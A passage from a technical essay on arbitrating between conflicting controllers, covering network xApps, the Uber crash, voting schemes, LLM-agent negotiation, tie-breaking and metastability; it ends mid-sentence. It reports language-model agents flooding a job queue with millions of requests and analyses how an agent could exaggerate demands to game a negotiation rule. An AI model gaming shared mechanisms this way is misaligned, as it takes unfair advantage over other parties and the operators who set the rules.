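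The "live" network in these tests was also a simulation, built from the same model as the twin. The twin was accurate for the first ten steps, which gave the arbiter a good power level to return to. The researchers chose the limit of 1 because it worked best on the same runs they report results from. In a network where the best power level changes quickly, the stored level could soon be out of date.

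Cinemre and colleagues raise two objections to using a digital twin to choose between commands. Testing every proposed command may take too long, and if a twin can reliably evaluate commands, it is less clear why the operator needs trained xApps to propose them.

### Whether to intervene at all

Some conflicts end without intervention. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* describes an arbiter that first decides whether to act. The conflict is between a coverage xApp, which requests more power when the signal is weak, and an energy-saving xApp, which requests less. The operator's target is a signal strength of at least −95 dBm, and a signal of −90 dBm is stronger than one of −95 dBm.

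1. The arbiter adds both requested changes to the weakest current signal. If one xApp asks for 1 decibel more and the other for 1 less, the prediction is no change.
2. It allows for an error of 3.36 decibels either way, a margin that covered about 95% of past errors.
3. If the signal would meet the target even in the pessimistic case, the arbiter carries out both requests.
4. If the signal would miss the target even in the optimistic case, it reduces or blocks the power cut.
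5. In between, it holds back the power cut and waits for up to two cycles of half a second. If the outcome is still uncertain, it proceeds as in step 4.

The researchers tested this in a simulation with 13 base stations and 117 phones. The first three rows of the table are averages over 20 runs, and the last comes from a single run with 400 conflicts:

| | No arbitration | Coverage xApp has priority | Triage |
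|---|---|---|---|
| Data rate | 68.40 Mbit/s | 76.80 Mbit/s | 80.15 Mbit/s |
| Energy used by the radio units | 4,512.7 J | 4,425.6 J | 4,396.3 J |
| Decisions with signal below target | 92.8% | 78.5% | 58.2% |
| Conflicts in which the arbiter changed the commands | 0 | 400 | 381 |

With fixed priority, the low-priority energy saver lost all 400 conflicts. Triage did little to change this. The paper reports 30% fewer interventions because the arbiter fully intervened in only 280 conflicts, but it also held back the power cut in another 101. The paper acknowledges that the reduction is only 4.75% if these count as interventions.

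The improvements in signal and energy use are hard to explain from the rules alone. In any single conflict, triage never allows more power than fixed priority does, yet it left fewer decisions with a weak signal. Blocking every power cut also used less energy than allowing them all. Both results may come from the effects of one cycle on the next, but the paper does not show how.

The safety guarantee is also narrow. It only limits the chance that a tolerated conflict leads to a signal below the target, provided that future prediction errors resemble past ones. The arbiter tolerated only 19 conflicts in the run with 400. The signal was still too weak in more than half of all decisions, so choosing safely between two xApps did not ensure good coverage.

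### Switching one controller off

The crudest way to give one controller priority is to switch the other off. This prevents conflict between them but removes whatever protection the disabled controller provided. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off. The US National Transportation Safety Board's main report on the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

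The vehicle was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system added. Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were active when a person drove and switched off automatically when Uber's system drove. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for this. The radars of both systems used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and Volvo had not designed the brake module to assign priority if it received braking commands from both systems. The companies avoided conflicting commands by disabling one of the two sources.

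That left Uber's system and the human operator. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the sequence of events:

- 5.6 seconds before impact, at 44 mph, the system first detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. It then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed.
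- 1.2 seconds before impact, it recognised an emergency. To avoid sudden manoeuvres after false alarms, Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over.
- 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had limited how hard the system could brake, and if braking within those limits could not prevent a crash, the system did not brake hard to soften it either.
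- 0.02 seconds before impact, the operator took hold of the steering wheel. The car was travelling at 39 mph.

Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and direction. The system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car missed her, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. It may also have overestimated the braking. The car was travelling at about 43 mph, so it would have had to slow by more than 30 mph to hit her at less than 10 mph, but the NTSB gives the system's maximum speed reduction for pedestrians as 28 mph.

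Uber also ran a simulation with its September 2018 software. The new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to prevent the crash. This result reflects several changes, including better path prediction, so it doesn't show what a priority rule alone would have achieved.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the missing priority rule, as the probable cause. She was distracted by her phone, and the NTSB listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. But it also found that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection and increased the risk.

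The technical obstacles had been solved by the time Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash. Its radars used a different frequency, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. The two companies had also agreed on which system takes priority, depending on the circumstances, when both command emergency braking.

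## Arbitration by combining decisions

An arbiter can build a new command from the controllers' commands by averaging them, counting votes or letting the controllers negotiate. The result may partly satisfy every controller, but it can also be a command that none of them would have sent.

### Averaging

Averaging is safe when everything between two acceptable commands is also acceptable. If one controller sets a room to 20 degrees and another sets it to 23, the average of 21.5 is close to both settings and does no harm. With the shared battery, averaging a command to charge at full power with one to discharge at full power leaves the battery idle, which achieves neither goal.

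In other cases the average is worse than either command. Suppose a robot is driving towards a post. One controller steers 20 degrees left and the other 20 degrees right. Either command would avoid the post, but their average is straight ahead, so the robot drives into it. Unequal weights may not help. If the first controller counts three times as much as the second, the robot steers 10 degrees left and may still hit the post.

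Some equipment has no intermediate setting, so the arbiter cannot average conflicting commands. A circuit breaker, for example, can only be open or closed.

### Voting over the whole range of commands

The robot fails to avoid the post because the arbiter receives only each controller's top choice, not its rating of driving straight ahead. *DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997) describes an architecture for mobile robots that supplies the missing ratings. Separate modules, each responsible for one task such as following a road or avoiding obstacles, vote on every possible action. The arbiter then selects an action without averaging commands.

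For steering, each module gives every available turn a vote between −1 and +1. The arbiter multiplies the votes by the module's weight, adds them up and picks the turn with the highest total. With invented votes and equal weights of 1, the robot's choice might look like this:

| Turn | Module that prefers left | Module that prefers right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard left | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
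| Soft left | +1.0 | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| Straight ahead | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Soft right | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| Hard right | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

The robot turns gently to the right. The modules disagree about the best turn, but both reject driving into the post, and their second choices determine which of the remaining turns the robot makes.

Many controllers produce a single command and no ratings of the alternatives. An engineer can still include such a controller by converting its command into a bell curve of votes that peaks at the commanded turn. Two equally high bell curves with standard deviation σ add up to a single peak midway between the commands if the commands are at most 2σ apart, and to two peaks if they are further apart. The arbiter therefore averages two commands that are close together and picks one of them when they are far apart. With a σ of 5 degrees, the commands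 to steer 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right produce two equally high peaks, so the arbiter also needs a tie-break.

As the robot moves, the votes change, and the best turn could keep switching between left and right. To prevent this, DAMN can include a module that votes against turning in the direction opposite to the current turn.

Other modules can outweigh a vote of −1, so it is not a veto. In some tests of DAMN, the module that avoided obstacles had a weight of 0.75 and the one that steered towards the goal had 0.25. A turn that the obstacle module rates at −1 then scores at most −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5, while a turn that it rates at v scores at least 0.75v − 0.25. The blocked turn therefore always scores lower than any turn that the obstacle module rates above −1/3. Equal weights don't guarantee this. If the goal module votes +1 for the blocked turn and −1 for a clear turn that the obstacle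 module rates at +1, both turns score zero.

DAMN uses a simpler rule for speed. Each module sets a maximum speed, and the arbiter chooses the lowest. This satisfies every module, but only because all the limits are upper limits. The rule would not work for the fan that must run fast enough to remove carbon dioxide and slowly enough to keep the building warm.

### The middle value of several channels

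Backup channels are meant to do the same job, so their commands should be nearly identical. The arbiter's main task is to keep a faulty channel from controlling the system. Butler (2008), in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, a NASA guide, describes three kinds of voting for this purpose:

- In exact-match voting, all channels work with identical data, so any difference between their outputs may indicate a fault. The arbiter uses the output that the majority agree on.
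- In median voting, the outputs only have to be close to one another. The arbiter uses the middle value, or an average of several middle values.
- In mechanical voting, each channel pushes the same part with a share of the force. The good channels overpower the faulty one, and feedback control corrects for the difference in force.

Suppose three channels command a valve to open to 40%, 41% and 95%, and the third is faulty. The average is 58.7%, far from both sensible values, but the median is 41%. If a faulty channel gives the middle value, that value lies between two correct ones and is still acceptable. The median is therefore safe with one faulty channel out of three, or two out of five.

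This protection depends on the channels failing separately. If two of the three have the same software error, they can outvote the correct one. One precaution is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification. Their programs may still share mistakes, and one suspected cause is the specification. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026), a blog post, notes that people often suggest this cause, but its writer knows of no published study that tests it.

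The logic that manages the channels can also be faulty, as it was in most of the problems that Butler reports from flight tests of an experimental F-16.

If the controllers have different goals, there is no particular reason to think the middle value is right. In the earlier example with three controllers, the cost controller commands +100 kW, the reserve controller commands −100 kW and the protection controller commands 0 kW. The median is 0 kW, so the system follows the protection controller. It would do so even if the battery were cool and needed no protection.

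### When correct programs disagree

Voting can fail even if every channel is correct. In *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) identified one way this can happen. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, two correct programs that round at different points in a calculation may get slightly different results. If each program compares its result with a threshold that lies between the two, they make different decisions.

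Suppose three separately written programs control the battery from the same sensor readings. Each should charge the battery if it holds less than 200 kWh. Otherwise, it should leave the battery idle if its calculated temperature is above 40 degrees, and discharge it if not. The differences in this table are larger than rounding would normally cause, to make them easy to see:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
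|---|---|---|---|
| Stored energy | 199.99 kWh | 200.01 kWh | 200.02 kWh |
| Below 200 kWh? | yes | no | no |
| Temperature | not needed | 39.99 degrees | 40.01 degrees |
| Above 40 degrees? | not needed | no | yes |
| Command | charge at 100 kW | discharge at 100 kW | stay idle |

The commands all differ, so none wins a majority vote, even though each is reasonable for a battery so close to both thresholds. With only one threshold, at least two of the programs would have agreed. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a textbook chapter on software fault tolerance, explains the problem with a similar two-threshold case.

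To solve the problem, programs whose values differ by less than some small amount ε would all have to get the same answer, without communicating, when they compare their values with any given constant. Brilliant and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general.

Rounding only moves the threshold at which the programs disagree. If they round to the nearest tenth, 199.94 becomes 199.9 and 199.96 becomes 200.0, so they still disagree. A tolerance has the same problem. If the programs treat anything above 199.9 as 200, values on either side of 199.9 lead to different decisions.

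No rounding rule, however clever, can guarantee agreement and still give results that depend on the measurement. Suppose a rule gives the same result for any two whole numbers that differ by 1. It must then give the same result for 1 and 2, for 2 and 3, and so on, and therefore for every whole number.

The programs could instead exchange their values before each comparison and all use the median. But programs with different designs may not calculate the same intermediate values, or may calculate them in a different order. The textbook chapter lists this among the impractical remedies.

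A more practical remedy is for each program to send a warning with its command whenever a value is close to a threshold. The arbiter ignores the commands with warnings and votes on the rest. With fewer commands in the vote, the system is less protected against a real fault. In the battery example, all three programs would send a warning, so the arbiter would have no command for that cycle.

How long the disagreement lasts depends on what the programs remember:

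- If they use only the current measurements, they agree again as soon as the values move away from the threshold.
- If they store a decision but keep reviewing it, they agree again after the next review. For example, flight programs may briefly choose different modes when an aircraft is near the height at which the mode changes.
- If they store a decision permanently, they may never agree again. One program may decide that a sensor has failed and ignore it from then on, while the others continue to use it. The textbook chapter sees only one practical response to this, which is to switch to a backup or fail-safe system.

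### Voting on each actuator separately

Many commands have several parts, and an arbiter may be tempted to settle each part by its own vote. Suppose three controllers share three valves, and a pump that can supply only two open valves at a time. Each controller respects this limit and opens a different pair:

| | Valve A | Valve B | Valve C | Valves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 | open | open | closed | 2 |
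| Controller 2 | closed | open | open | 2 |
| Controller 3 | open | closed | open | 2 |
| Majority for each valve | open | open | open | 3 |

Each valve gets two of the three votes to open, so the arbiter opens all three valves and overloads the pump. No controller proposed this, and every controller would have rejected it. The votes on single valves contain no information about the pump's limit, which applies only to the combination of open valves.

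The median can break a limit in the same way. Suppose three generators must together supply 100 kW, and three controllers propose splitting it as 60, 30 and 10 kW; 10, 60 and 30 kW; and 30, 10 and 60 kW. The median for each generator is 30 kW, so the total is only 90 kW. The average for each is 33.3 kW, which keeps the total at 100 kW. Averaging preserves any total that all the proposals share.

With the valves, the controllers could instead vote on complete commands. Each of the three pairs would then have one vote, and the arbiter would need a tie-break. The arbiter would have more information if each controller rated all eight combinations of open and closed valves, as DAMN's modules do with turns. It could rule out the combination that overloads the pump before adding up the ratings. Ten valves already have 1,024 combinations, so rating them all soon becomes laborious.

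### Negotiation between language-model agents

In a negotiation, the controllers can change their proposals in response to one another. The power-grid experiment by Poudel and colleagues compares three ways of organising such a negotiation. Besides the two batteries, the grid has two 300 kW diesel generators, for which the applications also make conflicting proposals. The cost application would run both generators at full power, while the resilience application would keep them off to save fuel.

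The language-model agents that represent the two applications do not have to reveal their objectives. They negotiate in one of these ways:

- In direct negotiation, they exchange offers with each other.
- In mediated negotiation, a third language-model agent collects the offers and proposes compromises.
- In the fixed procedure, an ordinary program calculates a compromise by formula, and the agents respond to it with new offers.

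The program's compromise is a weighted centroid, which means a weighted average of all the proposed settings. In round k, it is

c_k = Σᵢ wᵢ,ₖ · xᵢ,ₖ / Σᵢ wᵢ,ₖ,

where xᵢ,ₖ is agent i's proposal and wᵢ,ₖ is its weight. In the opening round all weights are 1. After that, they are

wᵢ,ₖ = distance(xᵢ,₀, c_{k−1}) / distance(xᵢ,ₖ, c_{k−1}).

An agent's weight is the distance from its opening proposal to the latest centroid, divided by the distance from its current proposal to that centroid. An agent that has halved its distance has a weight of 2.

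The following round is simplified by treating the two generators as one device and the two batteries as another. All values are in kilowatts, and the second proposals are invented:

| | Generators | Batteries | Distance from first centroid | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost agent, opening | 600 | +337.5 | 451.6 | 1 |
| Resilience agent, opening | 0 | −337.5 | 451.6 | 1 |
| First centroid | 300 | 0 | | |
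| Cost agent, second proposal | 300 | +337.5 | 337.5 | 1.34 |
| Resilience agent, second proposal | 0 | 0 | 300 | 1.51 |
| Second centroid | 141 | +159 | | |

The cost agent made concessions only on the generators, and the resilience agent only on the batteries. The centroid moved to a point with less diesel power and some battery discharge.

If both agents had moved straight towards the first centroid, it would have stayed where it was. To see why, subtract the old centroid from both sides of the formula:

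c_k − c_{k−1} = Σᵢ wᵢ,ₖ · (xᵢ,ₖ − c_{k−1}) / Σᵢ wᵢ,ₖ.

Each term in the upper sum is an agent's pull on the centroid. The agent's current distance is in the denominator of its weight, so it cancels out, and the pull's length always equals the agent's opening distance. Only the pull's direction depends on the current proposal. The first centroid is midway between the two opening proposals, so both pulls are equally long. If the agents approach it in a straight line, they pull in opposite directions and the centroid does not move, even if one agent has gone nine-tenths of the way and the other only a tenth.

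The centroid can therefore move only if at least one agent concedes more on one device than on another. In a sample reply that Poudel and colleagues print, for example, the cost agent cut its request for the generators from 600 to 336 kW but its request for the batteries only from 337.5 to 315 kW.

This trade helps the cost application without hurting the resilience application. The resilience application tries to keep the combined output of the generators and batteries low, so a kilowatt from one counts the same as a kilowatt from the other, and in the worked round the sum is 300 kW at both centroids. The cost application benefits more from the batteries than from the generators. No such trade is possible with the single shared battery because the two controllers can pull only in opposite directions, so the centroid stays at 0 kW.

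### What the grid experiment found

Poudel and colleagues ran 20 trials of each method and show one randomly chosen trial for each. Direct negotiation took five rounds and ended with the generators off and the batteries discharging at a combined 235 kW. Mediation took nine rounds. The fixed procedure reached its limit of ten rounds without agreement, so its last centroid became the result. In that trial, the cost agent kept proposing to discharge the batteries, while the resilience agent insisted on charging them and made smaller and smaller concessions.

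These round counts come from single trials, so they do not establish which method is usually fastest. The average results over all 20 trials are more informative. On this scale, 1 is the best possible outcome for an application and 0 is the worst:

| Method | Cost | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

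Both applications did better on average with direct negotiation or the fixed procedure than with the midpoint. The cost application gained almost nothing with mediation.

Direct negotiation also came closest to the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where neither application can gain unless the other loses, but its results varied most from trial to trial. Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure makes outcomes more consistent and fairer. The averages alone do not show the gain in fairness, since the gap between the two applications is 0.07 for both direct negotiation and the fixed procedure, and 0.12 for mediation. Direct negotiation could still be less fair in individual trials if it sometimes favoured one application and sometimes the other.

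All 20 trials used the same hour of the same simulated day, with the batteries half full at the start, so the opening positions were the same each time. The trials therefore measure how much the language model's behaviour varies, not how well the methods work in different situations. All the agents used Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the agents would compromise without being told to. The cost agent's printed instructions were to move towards the centroid, and included a warning that it would "not be considered in the future" if the agents didn't agree within ten rounds. Negotiation might also be unnecessary if the applications could disclose their objectives. Poudel and colleagues calculated the Pareto front with a conventional optimisation program, which could also have picked a point on it, although somebody would still have had to decide which point.

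### What a controller gains by exaggerating

If the arbiter takes the plain average of two commands, a controller can shift the result by half a kilowatt for every kilowatt by which it overstates its demand. Suppose the cost controller needs a discharge of 40 kW and the reserve controller needs the battery to stay idle. If both controllers command what they need, the average is a discharge of 20 kW. If the reserve controller instead asks for a charge of 40 kW, the average is zero, which is what it needs. The cost controller can respond by asking for more, and the two can keep escalating until they reach the battery's limits of 100 kW discharge and 100 kW charge. The arbiter can then no longer infer the controllers' needs from their commands, and the average would be zero even if the cost controller needed 80 kW.

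The median is much harder to exploit. Suppose three controllers need 20, 40 and 90 kW, so the median is 40. The third gains nothing by asking for 100, because the median stays at 40. The first can change the result only by asking for more than 40, which moves the result further from the 20 it needs. This works for a single quantity if each controller is better off the closer the result is to its own target. But an owner could still shift the median by installing several copies of the same controller.

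DAMN limits votes to between −1 and +1, but a module can still gain by exaggerating within those limits. In the steering example, the robot turns softly to the right. If the module that favors left lowers its vote for this turn from +0.4 to −1, the turn's total falls to zero and the robot turns softly to the left instead. If the other module also lowers its vote for the soft left turn to −1, both soft turns total zero. The hard right turn then wins with +0.2, although both modules originally rated the soft right turn higher.

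The weighted centroid is meant to reward agents for flexibility, but it does not prevent exaggeration either. The first centroid is a plain average, so an overstated opening proposal shifts it as before. In later rounds, each agent's pull on the latest centroid is proportional to the distance between that centroid and the agent's opening proposal. Later concessions do not reduce this pull, so an agent can open with an extreme demand, concede generously and keep its influence. Concessions do not increase the pull either, but they raise the weights in the denominator, which makes the centroid move less.

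The experiment by Poudel and colleagues does not test whether language-model agents would discover this strategy, because the cost agent's instructions required it to calculate its true optimum and use that as its opening proposal. To test this, researchers would have to let the agents choose their own opening proposals, then compare those proposals with the optimum that the application had calculated.

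An arbiter can discourage exaggeration by giving each controller a limited budget, such as 100 points a day to spend on its demands. A controller that spends 80 points on one evening hour has only 20 left for the rest of the day, so it has a reason to save points for the hours that matter most. The operator has to decide in advance how many points each controller should have.

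## Tie-breaking, and why an arbiter can be late

A tie occurs when the main arbitration rule ranks two or more options equally. The three controllers that each wanted a different pair of valves open would have tied, because every pair had one vote. A tie-break is a rule that picks between such options. A single arbiter can use almost any fixed rule, such as taking the first option on a list. Ties are harder to break for controllers that have no arbiter, especially if they are copies of one another.

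### Why identical agents tie

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so two copies that see the same situation make the same choice. If they clash and both withdraw, they are back in the same situation and clash again.

Language models usually choose with some randomness, but copies with the same view draw from the same probabilities. If a model picks option k with probability pₖ, two copies pick the same option with probability Σ pₖ². With two options, that is at least 50%, and more if the model has a favourite. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, give the general limit. When N copies choose independently among K options, the chance that they all choose differently is at most

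(1 − 1/K) · (1 − 2/K) · … · (1 − (N − 1)/K).

For two agents and eight options this is 87.5%, but for five agents and five options it is only 3.8%.

Yuan and colleagues also tested copies of one model in a simple game. Two agents had ten steps to collect eight balls without exchanging messages. An agent got a ball only if the other did not select it in the same step. With the model's randomness turned off, the agents never completed the task. Naming one "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference, because the names did not determine who should take which ball.

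Asking each agent to predict what the other would do helped only partly. An agent that predicts its copy tends to repeat its own reasoning, and these predictions were right only about 30% of the time when the agents had to divide the balls. Telling each agent to work out a division of labour and take the part that matched its role succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, compared with 71.1% for prediction, across all the scenarios, including some in which agents had to choose the same target. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) also finds that copies tend to make the same choice when they need to differ, and that knowing they are identical gives them no way to break the tie.

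Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the same tendency in larger groups. In an early version of one experiment, agents based on the same model started at once and had to build a computer game together. Of 30 agents, 18 gave their branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". They could have chosen almost any name, so their choices would rarely have matched without a shared preference.

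In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. This is weaker evidence that the agents behave alike than the branch names are, because asking more often helps an agent whatever the others do, so a mixed group might have sent as many requests. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to behave less alike than these did, since they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models.

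### Electing a leader

Controllers can settle all their later ties at once by choosing a leader whose decision counts. However, choosing the leader is itself a tie. In 1980, the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved that identical deterministic computers connected in a ring cannot be sure of electing one. The lecture notes *Leader Election* give the reasoning for computers that work in step:

1. All the computers start in the same state.
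2. In each round, they all send the same messages, so they all receive the same messages.
3. They all do the same calculation with the same data, so they end the round in the same state.
4. If one computer ever declares itself leader, all the others do so in the same round.

Knowing how many computers there are does not help them break the tie. Fokkink explains in *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks* that removing the common clock does not help either. Differences in speed may then happen to break the tie, but messages can also arrive in an order that keeps restoring the symmetry, so no program can guarantee a leader.

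The proof depends on the ring's symmetry. In a star-shaped network, a simple rule can make the middle computer the leader because it has more connections than the rest. On a shared system, the leader could be the agent with the only direct connection to the battery.

### Numbers, coin tosses and random delays

The most direct way to break the symmetry is to give each controller a unique number and let the lowest or highest number win. The ordering rule in *DPBench* also relied on numbers. This method settles the tie immediately and with certainty, but something outside the agents has to assign the numbers, because an operator who copies an agent may copy its number too. The same controller also wins every time unless the rule rotates the order. If that controller has crashed, the others may wait for it indefinitely.

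Agents can break ties by random choice, which needs no numbers. Suppose two agents each pick one of two pumps by a fair coin toss, and toss again whenever they pick the same one. The chance that they pick the same pump in any round is 1/2, so the chance that they are still tied after n rounds is (1/2)ⁿ. On average they need two rounds.

In *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, Itai and Rodeh extend this to a ring of any known size. In each phase, every computer still in the running becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*, where *a* is the number of computers still in the running. If there is one candidate, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they enter the next phase. If there are none, the same computers repeat the phase. Even in a very large ring, choosing a leader takes about 2.44 phases on average.

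These figures assume fair and independent random numbers, which language models do not reliably produce. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for random picks 200 times in each of several formats. It answered "heads" in 85% of coin tosses and chose 7 in 97% of picks from 1 to 10. If two agents had these habits and made each pick afresh, they would still clash this often:

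| Rounds | Fair coin | 85% heads | 7 in 97% of picks from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 74.5% | 94.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 22.9% | 73.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.3% | 54.4% |

For these two agents, picking one of ten numbers is therefore a worse way to break a tie than tossing a coin. Five other model families also had favourite numbers between 1 and 100, though not always the same one. The problem has not disappeared since GPT-4o, which is now an old model. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models toss an almost fair coin in one language and nearly always give the same answer in another.

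The remedy is to make the choice with an ordinary random number generator and give the agent the result. Each agent's generator needs a different starting value, because copies of a generator with the same starting value produce the same numbers.

With random waiting, each agent waits for a random time and the first to act wins. This works only if the others notice the winner's action before their own waits end. Raft, a method for keeping identical records on several servers, uses random waits to elect its leader. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (2015), a blog post about the paper of the same name by Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), gives 150 to 300 milliseconds as a typical range. If a message takes 15 milliseconds, two servers start within that time of each other in 19% of elections. After a split vote, they draw new waits. Language-model agents that need 30 seconds to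 notice a claim would have to draw their waits from a range five minutes wide to get the same 19% rate.

When agents don't know how many others are competing, they can lengthen the range after every clash. Suppose two agents choose between two time slots, then four, then eight, and so on. The chance that they still clash after n rounds is

1/2 · 1/4 · … · 1/2ⁿ = 1/2^(n(n+1)/2),

which is already below one in a thousand after four rounds. The price is a longer wait.

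Making agents wait longer after each refusal would also have reduced the load on Anthropic's job queue. If an agent waits a thirtieth of a second after its first refusal and doubles the wait after each further one, its first 20 waits add up to 9.7 hours. At a constant 30 requests a second, it would send over a million requests in that time. However, an agent that ignored this rule and kept asking would get most of the free places.

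### Buridan's principle

A single arbiter can fail to decide in time, even though it has no copy to tie with. Suppose the shared battery's arbiter obeys whichever command arrives first. If the two commands arrive almost together, the arbiter may take unusually long to determine which came first.

Lamport (1984), in *Buridan’s Principle*, argues that no design can rule this out. He named the principle after the old problem of an ass that starves between two equally distant bales of hay, because it has no reason to prefer either. His argument has three premises, given here for the battery:

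1. **The arbiter responds continuously.** A tiny change in when a command arrives makes only a tiny change in the arbiter's physical state at any given later moment.
2. **The input varies continuously.** The cost controller's command can arrive a second before the reserve controller's, a second after it, or at any time in between.
3. **The choices are separate.** If 5 volts on the arbiter's output wire means discharge and 0 volts means charge, 2.5 volts means neither.

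For a fixed deadline, the voltage at the deadline depends on when the cost controller's command arrives. It is 5 at one extreme of arrival time and 0 at the other. Because the voltage changes without a jump, it must be 2.5 for some arrival time in between, and by the first premise it is also close to 2.5 for slightly earlier and later arrivals. For all arrival times in this range, the arbiter has made no choice by the deadline. A later deadline can narrow the range but, by the same argument, cannot eliminate it.

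When two commands arrive almost together, it hardly matters which goes first, but the arbiter still has to pick one, and it can take too long to do so. Lamport's example of a human arbiter is a driver at a railway crossing who could safely cross before the train or wait, but hesitates between brake and accelerator until the car is on the track. Lamport doesn't know whether this has ever caused an accident, and remarks that investigators would be unlikely to look for it.

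### Ways around the principle

Digital computers have continuous inputs too, even though the numbers in their memory are discrete. A program that checks whether a stored value is below 200 always finishes, because each bit is clearly 0 or 1 by the time the program reads it. But when a sensor converts a charge level into a number, or a computer checks whether a message has arrived, a circuit makes a discrete choice based on a continuous quantity. Digital design therefore confines the problem to the circuits that receive inputs, where engineers can deal with it once.

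Randomness breaks ties between identical agents, but it doesn't prevent an arbiter from being late. The argument that it would is that random vibrations soon knock a balanced ball off a knife edge. Lamport replies that vibrations stop anyone from balancing the ball on purpose, but are as likely to keep up a ball that lands there at random as to knock it off. Coin tosses work for the two agents because they give each one a different input, but a circuit must still pass through the states in between to get from one state to the other.

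A third proposal is a default, such as "if undecided after one second, charge the battery". The arbiter then has to determine whether it is still undecided when the second ends. If a voltage is just reaching the level for "discharge" at that moment, the arbiter can be late in determining this too, so the default doesn't remove the problem.

The principle does leave some real ways out, each of which gives up one of its conditions:

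- The designer can remove the decision by always giving the same answer. A driver who always waits for the train is never undecided, but also waits when the train is an hour away.
- If a mixture of the options is acceptable, as with two room temperatures, the arbiter does not have to make a discrete choice.
- The arbiter can take as long as it needs if the system is safe in the meantime. Lamport describes a driver heading for a tree who can pass it on either side. If the driver slows down more the more directly the car is heading for the tree, the car can always stop in time, and the driver can then hesitate without danger.

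The argument depends on its first premise, continuity, which Lamport defends as something physicists generally require of a theory. He also analyses one quantum device that seems to escape the principle but does not. He concedes that no experiment could prove that a decision takes unlimited time. In practice, the principle means that a decision may occasionally take far longer than usual. According to Lamport, a test circuit that searches for the critical inputs can make an arbiter that normally decides within a microsecond hang for milliseconds.

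### How quickly indecision fades

Engineers call a circuit that is stuck between 0 and 1 metastable. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, explains how it gets out. The circuit has two points whose voltages start almost equal, and it amplifies the difference between them. A starting difference V₀ grows to V₀·e^(t/τ) after time t, where τ is a constant of the circuit. The circuit has decided once the difference reaches some level V₁, which takes

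t = τ · ln(V₁/V₀).

The circuit therefore takes longer to decide when the starting difference is smaller, and with a difference of exactly zero it would never decide. It is still undecided after time t if V₀ was below V₁·e^(−t/τ). If V₀ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and V₁, the chance that the circuit is still undecided is e^(−t/τ), which falls exponentially with t.

In one of Ginosar's calculations, a chip reads an outside signal a billion times a second, and the signal changes 100 million times a second. The circuit becomes metastable if the signal changes within a window of 20 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) around a reading, which happens two million times a second. If τ is 10 picoseconds, the chance that the circuit is still metastable after a wait of one nanosecond (a billionth of a second) is e^(−100), so it fails on average once in 4 × 10²⁹ years.

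The margin can shrink sharply. In a second calculation, low voltage and high temperature raise τ to 100 picoseconds and the window to 200 picoseconds, while the signal changes only 1,000 times a second. With a wait of one nanosecond, the formula gives a failure every 110 seconds. Each extra nanosecond makes failures about 22,000 times rarer, so a wait of two nanoseconds gives one every 28 days, and a wait of three gives one about every 1,700 years. Ginosar rounds these intervals to one minute, one month and 1,000 years.

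He also warns against letting two circuits read the same outside signal separately, since one may settle on 1 and the other on 0. In a spacecraft he calls J, this fault switched on too many units at once and destroyed the power supply during ground tests. It is safer for one circuit to read the signal and pass the result to the rest.

The exponential law applies to circuits in which a small imbalance grows in proportion to its size. Agents may not behave this way. Some agents in *DPBench* kept waiting until their time ran out.

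### Agreement when a controller may have crashed

Groups of controllers that must agree face a different limit. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no deterministic procedure for agreeing on one value is certain to finish, even when at most one computer may stop without notice. The proof assumes that each computer starts with a proposal of 0 or 1, that the computers have no synchronised clocks, and that every message arrives eventually but can take any length of time.

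The source of the trouble is that the others cannot distinguish a crashed computer from a slow one. The proof runs roughly as follows:

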